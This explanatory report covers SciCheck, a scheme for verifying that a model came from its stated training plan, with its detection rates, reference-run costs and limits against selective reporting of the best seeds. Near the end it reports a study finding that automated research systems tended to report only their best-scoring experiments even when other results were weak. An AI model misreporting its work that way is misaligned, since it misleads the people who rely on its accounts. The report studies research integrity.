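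The only dishonest runs that passed were partly invented. When a tenth of the run was invented, 31% to 47% passed. At three tenths, 2% to 4% passed, and at half, none did. These figures are roughly what ten random draws should give. With 29 draws, the verifier would catch 95% of runs in which a tenth was invented, and replay would take one to four seconds.

Nguyen and colleagues tried three statistical detectors, the Anomaly Transformer and two standard alternatives, and none could reliably recognise the invented runs. When comparing a random invented run with a random honest one, the detectors rated the invented run as more unusual at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test for repeated statistics also failed because of the added noise.

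The high F1 scores partly reflect the choice of attacks. A forger who invented only 1% of a run would pass about 90% of the time, and the experiments included no such forgers.

SciCheck rejected no honest runs of the fully connected network or the autoencoder, but it rejected 4.4% of honest convolutional network runs. That rate would matter more in practice than in the tests, where three quarters of the runs were dishonest. If only one in twenty runs were dishonest, and the cheating methods were the same, nearly half of the rejected convolutional runs would be honest.

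### The cost of a reference run

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the network, mostly because of the reference run. The table gives times in seconds for networks with 300,000 weights. The last column estimates how long it would take to replay every segment, based on the time taken to replay ten.

| Network | One retraining | Full verification | Ten replays | All replays (estimate) |
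|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 24.8 | 51.6 | 0.38 | 25 |
| Convolutional | 7.0 | 12.0 | 0.88 | 7.3 |
| Autoencoder | 6.2 | 14.6 | 0.34 | 6.8 |

Replaying every segment would therefore take about half as long as SciCheck's verification. It would also be much more likely to catch a single false segment, which ten draws find only 1.5% to 12% of the time. The scientist would have to keep all the checkpoints or send them to the verifier after each epoch. The verifier would still need a tolerance, but might be able to set it by replaying a few segments of a much shorter run. The reference run is therefore hard to justify for a single submission.

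A reference run makes more sense when many submissions share it. In the main experiment, SciCheck used each reference run to check 60 submissions. For the fully connected network, this reduces the average time to about 1.2 seconds per submission, or 5% of the time needed to retrain it, excluding the time to score the statistics. Even with only three submissions per reference run, SciCheck takes less time than retraining each network.

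But the submissions must follow the same blueprint, because different settings would change the statistics. A shared reference run could suit a benchmark with a fixed training recipe, or a study that repeats one experiment with many random seeds. If a scientist posts a new blueprint after a rejection, it needs a new reference run. Verifiers who share a run must also trust whoever made it, and should keep its statistics private so that a forger can't copy them. Nguyen and colleagues assume an honest verifier and leave dishonest ones to future work.

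A shorter reference run would save time, but the check would reject more honest runs. In the main experiment, the verifier trained on 30% of the scientist's data for as many steps as the scientist took on the full dataset. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the reference run to the scientist's number of epochs, about a third as many steps, the statistics rejected 8.9% of honest fully connected runs and 4.4% of honest convolutional ones. The share of dishonest runs that passed did not change.

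Whether SciCheck is worth more than a plain rerun also depends on what people want to know. A rerun tests whether the method gives a similar result a second time, which matters most for a published finding, while SciCheck tests whether a particular model came from the stated plan, which matters if other scientists will use that model. The reference run could do both if the verifier trained on all of the scientist's data, because the verifier's model would then provide a second score to compare with the scientist's. In the experiments, training on all the data took no extra steps and made no clear difference to detection.

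### The best of many honest runs

Selective reporting means publishing the best of several attempts without mentioning the others. Every step of the published run can be genuine, so replaying it reveals nothing wrong.

The choice of random seed alone can noticeably change a network's accuracy. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) describes training the same image-recognition network with 500 random seeds. Its accuracy ranged from 76.03% to 79.64%, with a mean of 77.56% and a standard deviation of 0.68 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 runs will average about 78.8%, which is 1.3 points above the mean with no improvement in the method. In a simulation using another network, choosing the best three of ten runs made a method appear to beat itself in 345 of 1,000 comparisons under a common rule of thumb, and in 141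 under a standard statistical test.

The effect of choosing the best seed depends on the size of the dataset. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured this effect on 2,047 tabular datasets. Choosing the best seed raised the average score by 0.045 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1. The gain disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 rows.

Companies can do the same with finished models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the top score by about 50 points.

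SciCheck's ledger helps readers judge such results because it keeps the failed attempts. If a scientist posted a dozen blueprints and only one produced a narrow improvement, readers can take the other eleven into account. But the scientist can hide the failures by doing the runs in private and posting only the best one. At 25 seconds per run, one processor could try more than 3,000 settings in a day.

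Deriving the random seed from a ledger entry made after the blueprint, much as in Zhao and colleagues' protocol, would prevent the scientist from choosing a lucky seed in advance. The scientist could still privately try many settings and post the ones that did best on the test data.

Psychologists have the same difficulty with preregistration, the practice of posting a hypothesis and methods before an experiment. *How to Crack Pre-registration* warns about "infinite re-experimenting", in which researchers keep repeating an experiment in private. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, although some economists have argued that it is of little use when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper proposes a form on which researchers state how many versions of their instructions they tried, which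 models they tested, and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. A blueprint could include a similar statement, although the verifier would have to take the scientist's word for it.

Automated research systems can record more of this exploration. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. Both tended to report the experiments with the best test results, even when the training or validation results were weak. A language model that looked for this and other flaws was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Such a system could post every run to the ledger automatically, but the scientist could still do some runs outside the system.
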